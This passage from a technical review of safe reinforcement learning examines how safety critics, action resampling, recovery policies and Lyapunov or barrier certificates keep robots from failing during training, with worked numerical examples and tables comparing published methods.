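It's less clear how much of the improvement came from the conservative loss. Performance was nearly the same with $\alpha$ set to 0.05, 0.5 and 5. If the size of the overestimate were decisive, a hundredfold increase in its weight should have made the agent visibly more cautious. The paper reports no run with $\alpha=0$, which would have separated the effect of the loss from the effects of the veto and the learned penalty. The advantage over Q-ensembles is the best evidence for the loss, because that baseline also has a safety critic.

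In a further test with the car, the researchers put 1,000 transitions, labelled safe or unsafe by hand, into the buffer before training. This reduced failures for every method and for CSC most of all, which fits its origin in offline learning. In another test, the car received a penalty for every step in a trap instead of a single report at the end. CSC again failed less than the baselines, although the researchers note that this signal makes the problem easier.

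### What the authors concede

Failures persisted even with $\chi=0$. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute them mainly to errors in the critic early in training, which their theory doesn't account for. The average failure rate dropped below the specified threshold after about 500 episodes, and on a physical robot the failures before then would be expensive. The conservative loss can't help much that early, because it changes the estimates of some actions relative to others, and a critic trained on almost no failures has little information about how dangerous any action is.

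They also concede that on tasks that are hard to solve, such as those where the robot is unstable, "our approach will fail without additional assumptions". In the walking task, for instance, all the methods started from a controller that could already keep the robot standing, so CSC learned to walk from a policy that rarely fell. This starting policy is close to the safe baseline policy that the Lyapunov methods require, which the authors count as an extra assumption when other methods make it. They suggest training on a sequence of tasks, starting with ones where safety is easy.

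### When caution stops the agent from learning

An agent can stay safe in most mazes by never moving, and *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Doan, Le and Ta, 2025) describes an agent that came close to doing this. It had to cross a grid while avoiding lava and received a reward only at the goal. Its safety critic combined the value functions from four related mazes and marked an action as unsafe if its estimated value was below the average for that state. Some action nearly always falls below the average, so the critic raised false alarms even in cells with no lava nearby. The agent replaced unsafe actions 95% of the time.

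The overcautious agent earned no reward in any of the three mazes, and a map of its visits in one maze shows that it stayed near the starting cell. Doan and colleagues corrected this by training a network to place safe and unsafe observations far apart, and by letting the critic intervene only when the current observation was close to ones that had previously led to unsafe outcomes. The new agent explored the whole grid and reached the goal. It entered the lava more often than the overcautious agent, but much less often than agents with no safety mechanism. The tests used three random seeds, and the returns varied widely in two of the mazes.

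That critic did not use CSC's loss, so the experiment is evidence about false alarms in general. CSC can get stuck in a different way. When the critic rates an action above a threshold, the robot draws another action from its policy, so vetoed actions don't reach the buffer even if the policy keeps proposing them. Suppose the robot at the junction proposes left and right equally often and the critic vetoes every right turn, so the buffer contains only left turns. With no right turns in the buffer to lower the estimate for turning right, the loss raises it to the cap of 1. If turning right was safe, the robot never collects the data that would correct the mistake.

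The same veto also makes the critic underestimate the danger of the permitted action, a left turn. Left turns make up 50% of the policy's proposals but all of the data, so the loss lowers their estimated danger by $0.5\times(1-0.5)=0.25$. This underestimate shrinks as the policy learns to stop proposing right turns, but the false alarm about them remains. A neural network would reduce both errors by generalising between similar actions.

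Later comparisons suggest excessive caution is common. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies agents that must reach a goal safely at the lowest cost, reports that competing methods often kept their costs low by staying in safe but unproductive regions and not finishing the task. A low failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without the reward or completion rate.

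### Other ways to make a cost critic pessimistic

Researchers still disagree about how much pessimism a cost critic needs. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies underestimated costs as a key reason agents break constraints during training. Its method stores unsafe states in a memory and adds a cost when the agent comes near them, with a correction to limit the resulting bias. By contrast, *Safety Modulation* (2025) adds a term to the critic's loss to prevent the critic from overestimating future risk.

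Several recent methods use a group of critics to make pessimistic estimates of danger. *Don't Trade Off Safety* adds a multiple of the group's standard deviation to its average estimate. If five critics average 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.02, a multiple of 2 gives 0.08, which exceeds a limit of 0.05. Unlike CSC's loss, this never lowers the estimate below the average for an action that is common in the data. The paper acknowledges that it also leaves fewer policies to choose from. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains four critics and uses the worst-case estimate to protect an agent after training. The paper calls this a heuristic and doesn't claim that the estimate is always an upper bound. Its agent was most conservative in a running task where the model's prediction errors were largest.

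A method can also apply pessimism selectively. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025), which learns from recorded data, pushes the estimated cost above a threshold only for actions that are unsafe or missing from the data. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li and Kooij (2026) train a critic that learns a distribution of future costs and estimates them conservatively, while the agent explores optimistically within a limit on cost. They report good safety in tests on speed limits, navigation and driving, with controlled costs during data collection.

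*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) gives the strongest guarantee among these recent methods, but under stronger assumptions. It starts with a cautious policy, obtained from a simulator or recorded data, and learns a set of plausible models of the dynamics. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then switching to the cautious policy. If the total would reach the budget, the cautious policy takes over for the rest of the episode. The expected cost stays within the budget throughout training as long as the true dynamics are among the plausible models, which the theory assumes with high probability. The method checks each action before the agent takes it, while CSC's bound covers only an average over actions. CSC, however, needs neither the models nor the cautious policy.

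### Keeping unsafe states out of the data

Safety critics that learn from failures need some failures in their training data. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, object to this and require that training never visit an unsafe state. They collect all the experience with a fixed behaviour policy, which the designer builds from a known controller or from safe recorded data. This policy need not be good at the task, but it must vary its actions enough for the agent to discover a better one.

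An agent that has never seen danger has no reason to avoid it, and may assign high values to untried actions. Lim and colleagues therefore tie the value estimates to the behaviour policy. The target for each transition is

$$y=r+\gamma\,\kappa\,\ln\sum_a\tilde\pi_b(a|s')\,e^{Q(s',a)/\kappa}$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the tie. The policy $\tilde\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy with a small probability added to every action, so that none has a probability of exactly zero. The target is a weighted version of the best next value, in which rare actions count for little. The final policy chooses actions in proportion to $\tilde\pi_b(a|s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\kappa}$.

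If the behaviour policy takes one action 99% of the time and another 1%, the rare action needs a value about $4.6\kappa$ higher to become equally likely. When $\kappa$ is small, this gap is small, so errors in the value estimates can still exceed it and make an unsafe action more likely after training.

Safety during training depends entirely on the behaviour policy. If that policy never leaves the safe set, the training data contain no unsafe states, but the method does not ensure that the policy stays there. Lim and colleagues allow for a small probability of visits to unsafe states in practice. In the version that uses recorded safe data, the agent learns only from the recordings and doesn't act during training, because a policy trained to imitate those data can still choose an action outside them.

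They tested the method on two small problems with five random seeds: FrozenLake, a 16-cell grid with holes, and CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole. In both, the agent outperformed the policy that had collected its data. On CartPole with a few fixed actions, it reached the best possible performance, while most of the baselines failed or were unstable. At equal returns, it generally kept the pole closer to upright. With continuous actions and a behaviour policy learned from data, however, it was overcautious and performed poorly, which they attribute to errors in the imitated policy. Some baselines did better in this setting by trying actions the data didn't support.

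The CartPole baselines were standard and offline reinforcement learning methods, including conservative Q-learning applied to reward. None of them had a cost critic, so the experiments don't measure how many more failures the stricter requirement would prevent than CSC. Both problems also have well-known controllers, so a safe behaviour policy is much easier to build for them than for a walking robot.

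## Choosing a safe action by random resampling

A safety critic estimates how dangerous an action is but doesn't supply a safer one. The safety layers described earlier calculate a replacement from the critic's slope. In CSC, Bharadhwaj and colleagues use random search instead. The robot draws an action from its current policy and draws again if the critic's estimate is too high.

### Two versions of the rule

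In the pseudo-code for CSC, the robot carries out the first draw that satisfies $Q_C(s,a)\le\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now a threshold on the estimated probability of failure. This preserves the policy's relative probabilities among acceptable actions. If two actions pass and the policy is three times as likely to draw one as the other, the robot is three times as likely to take it.

The main text describes a different rule, in which the robot makes 100 draws and takes the one with the lowest estimate among those at or below the threshold. If none passes, it takes the draw with the lowest estimate. Either way, it carries out the draw with the lowest estimate of the 100, so the threshold has no effect. The appendix mentions 100 only as a maximum, which suggests that the robot stops at the first acceptable draw and uses the lowest estimate only if none is acceptable.

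The two rules can lead to very different behaviour. Suppose the policy proposes speeds around 1 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.2, on an open floor where the critic's estimate is low but rises slightly with speed. If every draw passes, the first rule leaves the average speed at 1 m/s. The lowest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the second rule slows the robot to about 0.5 m/s, although the faster speeds also passed.

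Both rules also change how often the robot takes each action. The policy update treats the executed actions as ordinary draws from the policy, and the pseudo-code does not correct for the difference.

### A threshold close to zero

CSC recalculates the threshold for each epoch, or round of data collection:

$$\epsilon=(1-\gamma)\big(\chi-\hat V_C\big)$$

Here $\hat V_C$ is the average number of failures per episode in the previous epoch. With a limit of $\chi=0.03$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the threshold is at most 0.0003, and it reaches that value only after an epoch without failures. In the first epoch, the algorithm sets $\hat V_C$ equal to $\chi$, so the threshold is zero.

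The threshold turns negative once recent failures exceed the limit, which takes only one failure in an epoch of fewer than 34 episodes. A negative threshold rules out every draw as long as the critic's output stays between 0 and 1, so the fallback rule selects every action in the next epoch. Maximum caution makes sense after too many failures, but the robot then depends entirely on how well the critic ranks the draws.

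Even the highest threshold is very strict. A failure that is certain to occur 500 steps from now, the length of an episode in the experiments, has a discounted probability of 0.0066, or 22 times the threshold. If the current policy were sure to fail at some point in the episode, an exact critic would reject every action from the first step, including actions that didn't affect the outcome.

The algorithm is strict because it applies a limit from the proof to a different quantity. The limit is $1-\gamma$ times the unused budget, the same as the constant auxiliary cost of Chow and colleagues, who use it to cap how much more dangerous an action can be than the baseline's. The proof for CSC likewise only needs to limit the cost advantage $A_C$, which is how much more dangerous an action is than the policy's average. But the algorithm limits $Q_C$, which also includes the danger the policy faces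 anyway. If the policy has a 2% chance of failure in some state and the limit is 0.03%, the proof would allow actions with up to a 2.03% chance of failure, while the algorithm allows at most 0.03%.

The conservative loss makes acceptance even rarer. Under the favourable conditions described in the last section, it raises the critic's estimates by about 0.01 on average, more than 30 times the threshold. Bharadhwaj and colleagues stop after 100 draws so that the robot doesn't keep drawing forever. They acknowledge that the cap breaks the safety guarantee early in training, when the critic is inaccurate, but say that the guarantee holds during most of training. They don't report how often the robot used the fallback, which would show how much of training the guarantee covers.

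### When 100 draws miss

Suppose the critic is accurate and a share $p$ of the policy's draws is safe. The chance that all 100 draws miss is $(1-p)^{100}$.

| Share of draws that are safe | Chance that all 100 miss | Draws needed for a 99% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 90 |
| 1% | 37% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 4,603 |
| 1 in 4,096 | 98% | about 18,900 |

A small chance of failing to find a safe action at each step adds up over an episode. If only 5% of draws were safe in each state, the robot would fail to find a safe action about three times in 500 steps.

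The last row could describe a four-legged robot with three motors in each leg. If each of its twelve joints is safe over half its range, independently of the others, only one combination in $2^{12}=4{,}096$ is safe. But independence is a pessimistic assumption. If safety depended only on whether the robot leaned forwards or backwards, half the draws could be safe regardless of the number of joints.

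The chance of finding a safe action also depends on how widely the policy's actions vary. If they have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the nearest safe action is 0.5 away from the mean, only about one in 35,000 sets of 100 draws will reach it. With a standard deviation of 0.5, a single draw reaches it 16% of the time. Policies usually become less random as they learn, so the search tends to narrow just as the critic becomes more reliable. CSC's pseudo-code includes an optional bonus for randomness, which would slow this narrowing.

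A policy that has learned to avoid danger will propose a safe action on most steps, so resampling rarely takes many tries. Resampling is most likely to fail after a hard push or in an unfamiliar state, where the policy's usual choices are wrong.

Sometimes no action is safe. A car travelling at 20 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop. At 30 metres from a wall, every action leads to a collision, although full braking would halve the impact speed to 10 m/s. CSC's constraint cost is 1 for any failure, so the severity of the crash doesn't affect the critic's estimate. Braking gets a lower estimate only because later failures are discounted more. If the car acts ten times per second, braking delays the crash from step 15 to step 20, which lowers an exact estimate from 0.86 to 0.82. A critic error of a few percentage points could reverse that ranking. To prevent the collision, the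 critic has to reject high speeds at least 10 metres earlier.

### Why the lowest estimate is often an error

Choosing the lowest of many noisy estimates favours the actions whose danger the critic has underestimated. Suppose 100 actions each have a 10% chance of failure, and the critic's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The lowest estimate will average about 5%, half the true risk.

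This does no harm if all the actions are equally dangerous, but it causes problems when the critic is least accurate about the most dangerous ones. Suppose 90% of the policy's draws are familiar actions with a 5% chance of failure, which the critic estimates with a standard error of 1 percentage point. The other 10% are unfamiliar actions with a 20% chance of failure, which it estimates with a standard error of 10 percentage points.

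| How the robot chooses | Share of choices that are unfamiliar | True chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| One draw, no critic | 10% | 6.5% |
| First draw with an estimate of 5% or less | 1.5% | 5.2% |
| First draw with an estimate of 3% or less | 17% | 7.5% |
| Lowest estimate of 100 draws | 33% | 10% |

In this example, a robot that picks the action with the lowest estimated risk fails more often than one that ignores the critic. A lenient threshold works best because it accepts many familiar actions, while a strict one accepts mainly actions whose risk the critic has misjudged. At CSC's threshold of 0.03%, almost every action that passed would be unfamiliar.

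The example assumes that the estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, but CSC's conservative loss is meant to raise them. If it raised the estimates for the unfamiliar actions by 30 percentage points, those actions would almost never have the lowest estimate. But a robot that always takes the action with the lowest estimate fills the replay buffer with the actions it chose, and the loss then lowers their estimates further until enough failures correct them.

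### What random search does well

Resampling requires neither the critic's gradient nor a model of the dynamics, so it also works with a critic that isn't differentiable. It can also find safe actions that a local correction would miss. Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead and the robot can pass it by steering at least 0.6 to the left or right. If the policy proposes steering angles around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 23% of draws are safe, and the robot needs four or five draws on average to find a safe one. A gradient correction that starts at exactly 0 may not move, because the danger is highest there and its slope is zero.

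Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards* that CSC's repeated sampling takes too long for tasks that need an immediate response. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a computer can score all 100 draws in one batch, while the steps of a gradient search must run one after another.

Their own method, Adaptive Chance-constrained Safeguards (ACS), corrects the proposed action with L-BFGS, an optimisation algorithm that estimates the critic's curvature as well as its slope and usually takes fewer steps than ordinary gradient descent. A Lagrangian policy supplies the starting action, and Chen and colleagues assume that the best safe action lies in the same valley of the cost surface as that starting action. In the obstacle example, ACS might find the way round on one side, but it cannot check the other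 side.

ACS also uses a more practical limit than CSC. The designer sets a tolerated level of danger $\tau$, and the corrected action must satisfy

$$A_C(s,a)\le F\big(\tau-V_C(s)\big)$$

where $V_C$ is the policy's estimated danger in the state and $F$ is a concave function with $F(q)\le q$. Since $Q_C=V_C+A_C$, this always keeps $Q_C$ at or below $\tau$. With $\tau=0.05$ and $F(q)=q$, the robot may take any action with an estimated danger of up to 5%, and that limit doesn't shrink after a failure.

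In two manipulation tasks on real robots, Chen and colleagues report a 30% higher success rate, 65% fewer violations and fewer iterations than existing methods. These figures compare complete systems, so they don't isolate the effect of replacing random draws with L-BFGS.

### SQRL: learning what is dangerous on an easier task

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues developed a similar filter at about the same time in *Learning to be Safe* (2020). Because the safety critic is inaccurate early in training, their method, Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning (SQRL), trains it before the target task. The agent first practises an easier task in a setting where failures are tolerable, such as a simulator. It then uses its policy and safety critic on the target task, where the critic filters actions from the first step.

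The SQRL and CSC critics differ in how they account for later actions. CSC's critic estimates the danger of taking an action and then following the unfiltered policy, even though the robot will keep filtering its actions. A cautious action therefore looks dangerous if the unfiltered policy would choose a dangerous one afterwards. Srinivasan and colleagues train the SQRL critic on the behaviour of the filtered policy, so its estimates reflect what the robot will do.

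In the target task, SQRL draws $k$ actions, discards those whose critic estimates are above the threshold, and chooses randomly among the rest, favoring actions that are more likely under the policy. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. Using the lowest estimate only as a fallback makes SQRL less exposed to the critic's errors than the version of CSC that always uses it. During practice, SQRL looks for actions just below the threshold, since these best test whether the critic's boundary is in the right place.

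The paper includes a proof that every policy stays within the failure limit, under four assumptions. The critic must be exact, the practice data must cover everything the agent meets later, and any transition into failure must have a probability of either zero or more than the threshold. The fourth assumption is that every safe state has an action with some chance of leading to another safe state. This assumption fails for the car just before it hits the wall. It is also too weak for the proof, because it allows a state in which every action has a 90% chance of failure. No sampled action would pass there, and the fallback would exceed the limit. Srinivasan and colleagues don't claim that the assumptions hold in their experiments.

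They tested SQRL on three simulated tasks:

- In a navigation task with random disturbances, the agent could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer way round. It fell in about 1% of the time while learning the target task.
- Minitaur, a four-legged robot, practised running at 0.3 m/s and then had to learn to run at 0.4 m/s. It fell about 5% of the time, while soft actor-critic (SAC), without a safety critic, fell about three times as often.
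- A robot hand with 24 joints had to turn a cube further than it had in practice. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but SAC performed the task better.

The comparison also included CPO and three risk-averse methods, all with the same practice phase. The fall rates cover only the target task and exclude failures during practice. They also don't isolate the filter's effect, because SQRL adds a penalty on estimated danger to the policy's objective, and SAC had neither the penalty nor the filter.

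The threshold did affect behaviour in the lava task. The agent took the long way round at a threshold of 0.05 and crossed the bridge at 0.2. Both values are more than 150 times CSC's 0.0003, so the filter can distinguish between actions.

### Recovery RL: handing control to a second policy

Random draws are unlikely to find a safe action that the task policy almost never proposes. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) therefore trains a separate recovery policy whose only aim is to reduce danger. At each step, if the critic's estimate of the proposed action's risk is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead of the task policy.

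The recovery policy has two versions. The model-free version is a network that learns to output the action with the lowest estimated danger. The model-based version learns to predict the robot's motion and plans several steps ahead. In the tasks without images, it draws 400 candidate plans, keeps the best 40, draws new plans that resemble those, and repeats this five times. This is also a random search, but it can find actions very different from those the task policy would propose.

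Switching between policies complicates learning. If the task policy proposes driving forwards but the recovery policy reverses instead, the robot ends up further back. Thananjeyan and colleagues record this as the result of proposing to drive forwards, so the task policy learns that dangerous proposals don't lead to progress. When they recorded the action the robot took instead of the proposed one, the robot rarely completed its task. The safety critic, however, learns from the action taken, because it has to estimate what that action leads to.

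Like SQRL, Recovery RL trains its critic in advance. The researchers recorded 6,000 to 20,000 steps for each task, including 363 to 3,466 violations they caused on purpose, for example by steering the robot into the nearest obstacle. In a test on one task, performance fell sharply without this advance training, but 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good results.

The Recovery RL paper compares its method with an unconstrained agent and five safe methods on six simulated tasks, with ten random seeds each. The tasks included mazes and lifting a block without toplling its neighbours. Each method was scored by dividing its number of successes by its number of violations, after adding 1 to each. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method. This ratio is very sensitive when violations are rare. An agent with 100 successes scores 101 with no violations and 50.5 with one.

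On a da Vinci surgical robot that had to move around obstacles using camera images, Recovery RL's ratio was about three times that of the next best method. This test used three random seeds and compared Recovery RL only with the unconstrained agent and a Lagrangian method. All of these scores exclude the violations recorded during the preparation phase.

Handing over control can also make a robot too cautious, as the stuck cars in the driving tests by Li and colleagues showed.

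### What the experiments show about random selection

The paper on CSC contains no test of the same critic and policy update without resampling. The *Recovery RL* paper comes closer, because two of its comparison methods differ only in resampling. One is a Lagrangian method that penalises estimated danger. The other is SQRL, which the researchers implemented by adding resampling to the same method, with the same starting penalty weight. They plot the results of both but don't discuss how much resampling helped.

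Even this comparison may understate how well resampling works, because Thananjeyan and colleagues chose the critic's discount factor and threshold to suit Recovery RL and then used the same values for the other methods. A good threshold for handing control to a trained recovery policy isn't necessarily a good threshold for resampling an action.

They also recorded whether the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. If it was, the critic had detected the danger, but the robot still failed to avoid it.

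| Task | Model-free recovery | Model-based recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Lifting a block | 95% | 98% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Maze, from images | 72% | 58% |
| Surgical robot, from images | 0% | not tested |

In the first two tasks, most violations happened after the handover. The recovery policy may have chosen bad actions or taken over too late to prevent a violation. The figures don't show which. In every violation on the surgical robot, the critic failed to detect the danger, so a better way of choosing actions wouldn't have prevented those violations.

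The settings suggest that late warnings were common. For lifting a block with model-based recovery, the discount factor was 0.85 and the threshold was 0.35. With these values, an exact critic wouldn't trigger the handover until failure was certain and at most six steps away. A higher discount factor would give an earlier warning, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that if it was too high, the critic marked so much of the space as dangerous that it barely distinguished safe states from unsafe ones.

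They suggest that the robot could call a human supervisor where a recovery policy is hard to learn. On a robot that acts ten times per second, six steps would give the supervisor 0.6 seconds to respond.

Later work still uses a second policy. In *Adaptive Aggregation for Safety-Critical Control*, Zhang, Wu and Boulet (2023) combine policies from several earlier tasks to propose an action, and use a backup policy if a critic estimates that the action is unsafe. If the backup is a ready-made cautious policy, as in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, the robot doesn't have to search for a safe action in an emergency, as long as it switches while that policy can still keep it safe.

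## Lyapunov stability methods that model the nonlinear dynamics

A backup policy is useful only in states from which it can recover. If the policy steers towards a target state, its region of attraction is the set of starting states from which it succeeds. Control theorists estimate this region with a Lyapunov function, which for them is an energy-like function that decreases as the system moves, rather than a bound on future constraint cost. Safety then means staying inside the region, whose size depends on the nonlinearities in the dynamics.

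### A system that is stable only near its target

Take a system with a single state variable $x$ and a target at zero:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-x+x^3$$

The cubic term has little effect near zero. At $x=0.1$ it is 0.001, compared with 0.1 for the linear term. Dropping the cubic term gives the linearisation $dx/dt=-x$, whose solution $x_0e^{-t}$ converges to zero from every starting point.

The Lyapunov function $V=x^2$ shows that the true system does not:

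$$\frac{dV}{dt}=2x(-x+x^3)=-2x^2(1-x^2)$$

This is negative for $0<|x|<1$, so $V$ falls and the system returns to the origin. The system is at equilibrium at $|x|=1$, and $V$ grows when $|x|>1$. The region of attraction is therefore $-1<x<1$. From $x=1.1$, the linear model predicts that the state shrinks to 0.46 after 0.88 units of time, but the true state has gone to infinity by then.

The linearisation does prove that some region around zero is stable, but it gives no information about the region's size.

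A level set of $V$ contains all states where $V$ is at most some number $c$. If $V$ falls at every state in the set except the target, $V$ is a certificate that the system can't leave the set, because leaving would require $V$ to rise above $c$. In the example, this condition holds for every $c$ below 1.

### Checking a learned model on a grid

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, applied this idea to a system whose dynamics are partly unknown. They start with a rough model and learn its errors with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction $\mu(x,u)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x,u)$ for each state $x$ and action $u$. They assume that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true next state is within $\beta\sigma$ of the prediction for all states and actions at once. If the Lyapunov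 function $v$ changes by at most $L_v$ per unit of distance, its next value is at most

$$U(x,u)=v(\mu(x,u))+L_v\,\beta\,\sigma(x,u)$$

A computer can't test this bound at infinitely many states, so they test it on a grid in which every state is within a distance $\tau$ of some grid point. The fall in $v$ may be smaller between grid points than at them, so the test includes a margin. At every grid point in the level set, the policy $\pi$ must satisfy

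$$U(x,\pi(x))<v(x)-L\tau,\qquad L=L_vL_f(L_\pi+1)+L_v$$

where $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ limit how fast the dynamics and the policy can change. If every grid point passes, the whole level set belongs to the region of attraction with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The cubic system shows how fine the grid must be. With time steps of 0.1, its motion is approximately $x'=0.9x+0.1x^3$. For $|x|\le0.9$ and $v=x^2$, the constants are $L_v=1.8$ and $L_f=1.14$, and without a policy $L$ is about 3.9. In one step, $v$ falls by 0.030 from $x=0.9$ and by 0.016 from $x=0.3$. If the model is exact, the test passes between $x=0.3$ and $x=0.9$ when $\tau$ is below 0.004, which requires about 220 grid points from −0.9 to 0.9.

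If the model's error could be as large as 0.005, the uncertainty would offset 0.009 of the decrease, and the grid would have to be 2.4 times finer. If the error could exceed 0.0087, no grid would be fine enough at $x=0.3$.

The test also fails very close to the target, where $v$ is smaller than the margin. A finer grid shrinks this neighbourhood but never removes it, so the neighbourhood needs a separate argument. This can use linearisation, which is accurate there.

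### Expanding the certified region

The algorithm uses the certified region to decide where the robot may collect data. It repeats four steps:

1. Adjust the policy to lower the task cost, with a penalty where the upper bound $U$ does not fall enough.
2. Find the largest level set in which every grid point passes the test.
3. Among the actions whose next state is sure to stay in that set, try the one whose outcome is most uncertain.
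4. Update the model with the result.

Each measurement reduces the uncertainty, so more grid points pass and the region can grow. If a policy update shrinks the region, the robot can go back to the previous policy.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that the robot in an idealised version of their method eventually explores as much as it could have with prior knowledge, to within a small error, of how $v$ changes in the safe region. The practical version keeps the safety guarantee but not the exploration guarantee.

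They tested it on a simulated inverted pendulum, a pole that a motor must keep upright. Beyond a certain angle, the motor is too weak to bring the pole back upright. The rough model was linearised, underestimated the mass and ignored friction, so the first controller was stable only in a small region. After 50 measurements, the certified stable region had grown and still lay within the true one. A neural network policy performed far better than the first controller, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

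The theoretical value of $\beta$ made learning slow, so the researchers fixed it at 2 in the experiment, which gave a weaker guarantee than the theorem. They acknowledge that the condition then holds with high probability at each state separately, but not jointly across all states. If the error is normally distributed, $\beta=2$ covers about 95% of cases at one state, but the chance that the error exceeds the bound somewhere on the grid can be much higher than 5%.

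### The price of more dimensions

The method requires a starting controller that is already stable near the target, and valid upper bounds on how sharply the dynamics and policy change. The test rejects safe states if those bounds are too high, and the proof is invalid if they are too low. Kushwaha and Biron list the need for a safe initial policy and the conservatism these bounds cause among the main obstacles for this kind of method.

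The grid is a harder obstacle. The table uses the 220 points per variable from the cubic example and an assumed checking speed of a billion points per second.

| System | State variables | Grid points | Time for one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 48,000 | under a millisecond |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | 2.3 billion | 2 seconds |
| Hopping robot | 12 | $10^{28}$ | 400 billion years |
| F16 fighter jet | 17 | $10^{40}$ | $10^{23}$ years |

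These figures are optimistic. The theorem measures distance by summing the differences in all the variables, so each axis needs a finer grid as variables are added. A policy that reacts sharply to small changes in the state has a larger $L_\pi$, which also requires a finer grid.

Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest using a fine grid only where necessary. They also note that the check doesn't have to run in real time, because the robot can keep using its last certified policy. This helps when a check takes an hour, but not when it would take too long to ever finish in practice. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (So and Fan, 2023) puts the practical limit for Hamilton–Jacobi analysis, a related grid method, at five continuous state variables.

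### Recovery as a condition on averages

Checking the Lyapunov condition on average over recorded data avoids the grid. In *Reinforcement Learning Control of Constrained Dynamic Systems*, Han, Tian and colleagues (2020) do this without a model of the dynamics. They aim for uniform ultimate boundedness, which means that from any start where the constraint cost is below some level $b$, the cost drops to a bound $\eta$ or less within a finite time and stays there. For example, a car that skids off the road must get back onto it and stay there.

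Let $c(s)$ be the expected constraint cost in state $s$ under the policy, and call a state unsafe if $c(s)\ge\eta$. The Lyapunov function $L(s)$ must lie between two fixed multiples of $c(s)$, and it must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(s')\mathbf{1}(s')-L(s)\mathbf{1}(s)\big]<-\alpha_3\,\mathbb{E}\big[c(s)\mathbf{1}(s)\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, and $\alpha_3$ is a positive constant. The average covers all steps up to $N$, the last step at which the system has any chance of being unsafe. The proof also assumes that the system settles into a unique long-run pattern of visits.

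Adding up the condition over the $N$ steps shows how much it demands. Each $L(s')$ cancels against the $L(s)$ of the following step, which leaves

$$\alpha_3\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\big[c(s_t)\mathbf{1}(s_t)\big]<\mathbb{E}\big[L(s_1)\mathbf{1}(s_1)\big]$$

If every episode starts in a safe state, the right-hand side is zero, so any nonzero probability of later entering an unsafe state violates the condition. The condition also can't hold if there is no last unsafe step, as with a drone that may meet a strong gust at any time. The theorem therefore suits recovery from one unsafe start better than protection against repeated disturbances.

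Han and colleagues built two algorithms on the theorem. Lyapunov Safe Actor-Critic (LSAC) reuses old data and enforces the condition with a learned penalty weight. Lyapunov Constrained Policy Optimization (LCPO) uses a trust region and a linearised constraint, as CPO does. They tested both algorithms in simulation on a cart with a pole, a point robot, a two-legged and a four-legged robot with speed limits, and a drone that had to stay below a ceiling.

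LSAC found safe policies on all five tasks and had almost no constraint cost during training, even though it started from random policies. The Lagrangian baseline failed to find a safe policy on some tasks. LCPO also had close to zero violations, while CPO earned slightly more reward on three tasks but often violated the constraints. The researchers did not compare LSAC or LCPO with the Lyapunov projections of Chow and colleagues.

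When a sudden push moved the cart or the point robot out of its safe region, LSAC recovered more often than the competing methods, though not from every push. When the researchers shrank the cart's safe region to a single point, LSAC failed and the pole fell almost immediately.

These are good results on larger systems than a grid could handle, but they do not certify stability. Han and colleagues concede that they only estimate the condition from samples, and they leave open how many samples a reliable guarantee would require.

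### Searching for the worst violation

*Learning Barrier Certificates* (Luo and Ma, 2021) looks for violations of the safety condition instead of averaging over data. Its method, Co-trained Barrier Certificate for Safe RL (CRABS), uses a barrier certificate, a function $h$ that is nonnegative at the start, is negative at every unsafe state, and never becomes negative once it is nonnegative. These properties keep the system safe forever, although it need not settle at a target.

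The design of $h$ ensures the first two properties automatically:

$$h(s)=1-\ln\!\big(1+e^{f(s)-f(s_0)}\big)-B(s)$$

Here $f$ is a neural network, $s_0$ is the starting state, and $B$ is a hand-designed function that is close to zero in typical safe states and above 1 in unsafe ones. At $s_0$, $h$ is about $1-\ln2=0.31$. In an unsafe state, $1-B$ is negative, and the logarithm lowers $h$ further.

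Training has to enforce the third property. CRABS learns several models of the dynamics and requires $h$ to stay at or above zero at the next state each model predicts. It searches randomly for the states that violate this condition most, then adjusts $h$ to correct the violations. Another term in the training objective favors a larger certified region.

While exploring, the robot considers a few random variations on its policy and takes one that should keep it in the certified region. If none qualifies, it uses the certified policy itself. The published pseudo-code accepts actions with a predicted $h$ as low as −1, which would include unsafe states. The threshold should be zero, so the −1 is presumably a misprint.

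Luo and Ma assume that the dynamics are deterministic and that the robot starts with a safe policy, even if that policy is useless at the task. They also assume that the true next state lies within the range the models predict. In practice, they roughly approximate that range with each model's average prediction, and they say that building a reliably calibrated model is an open problem.

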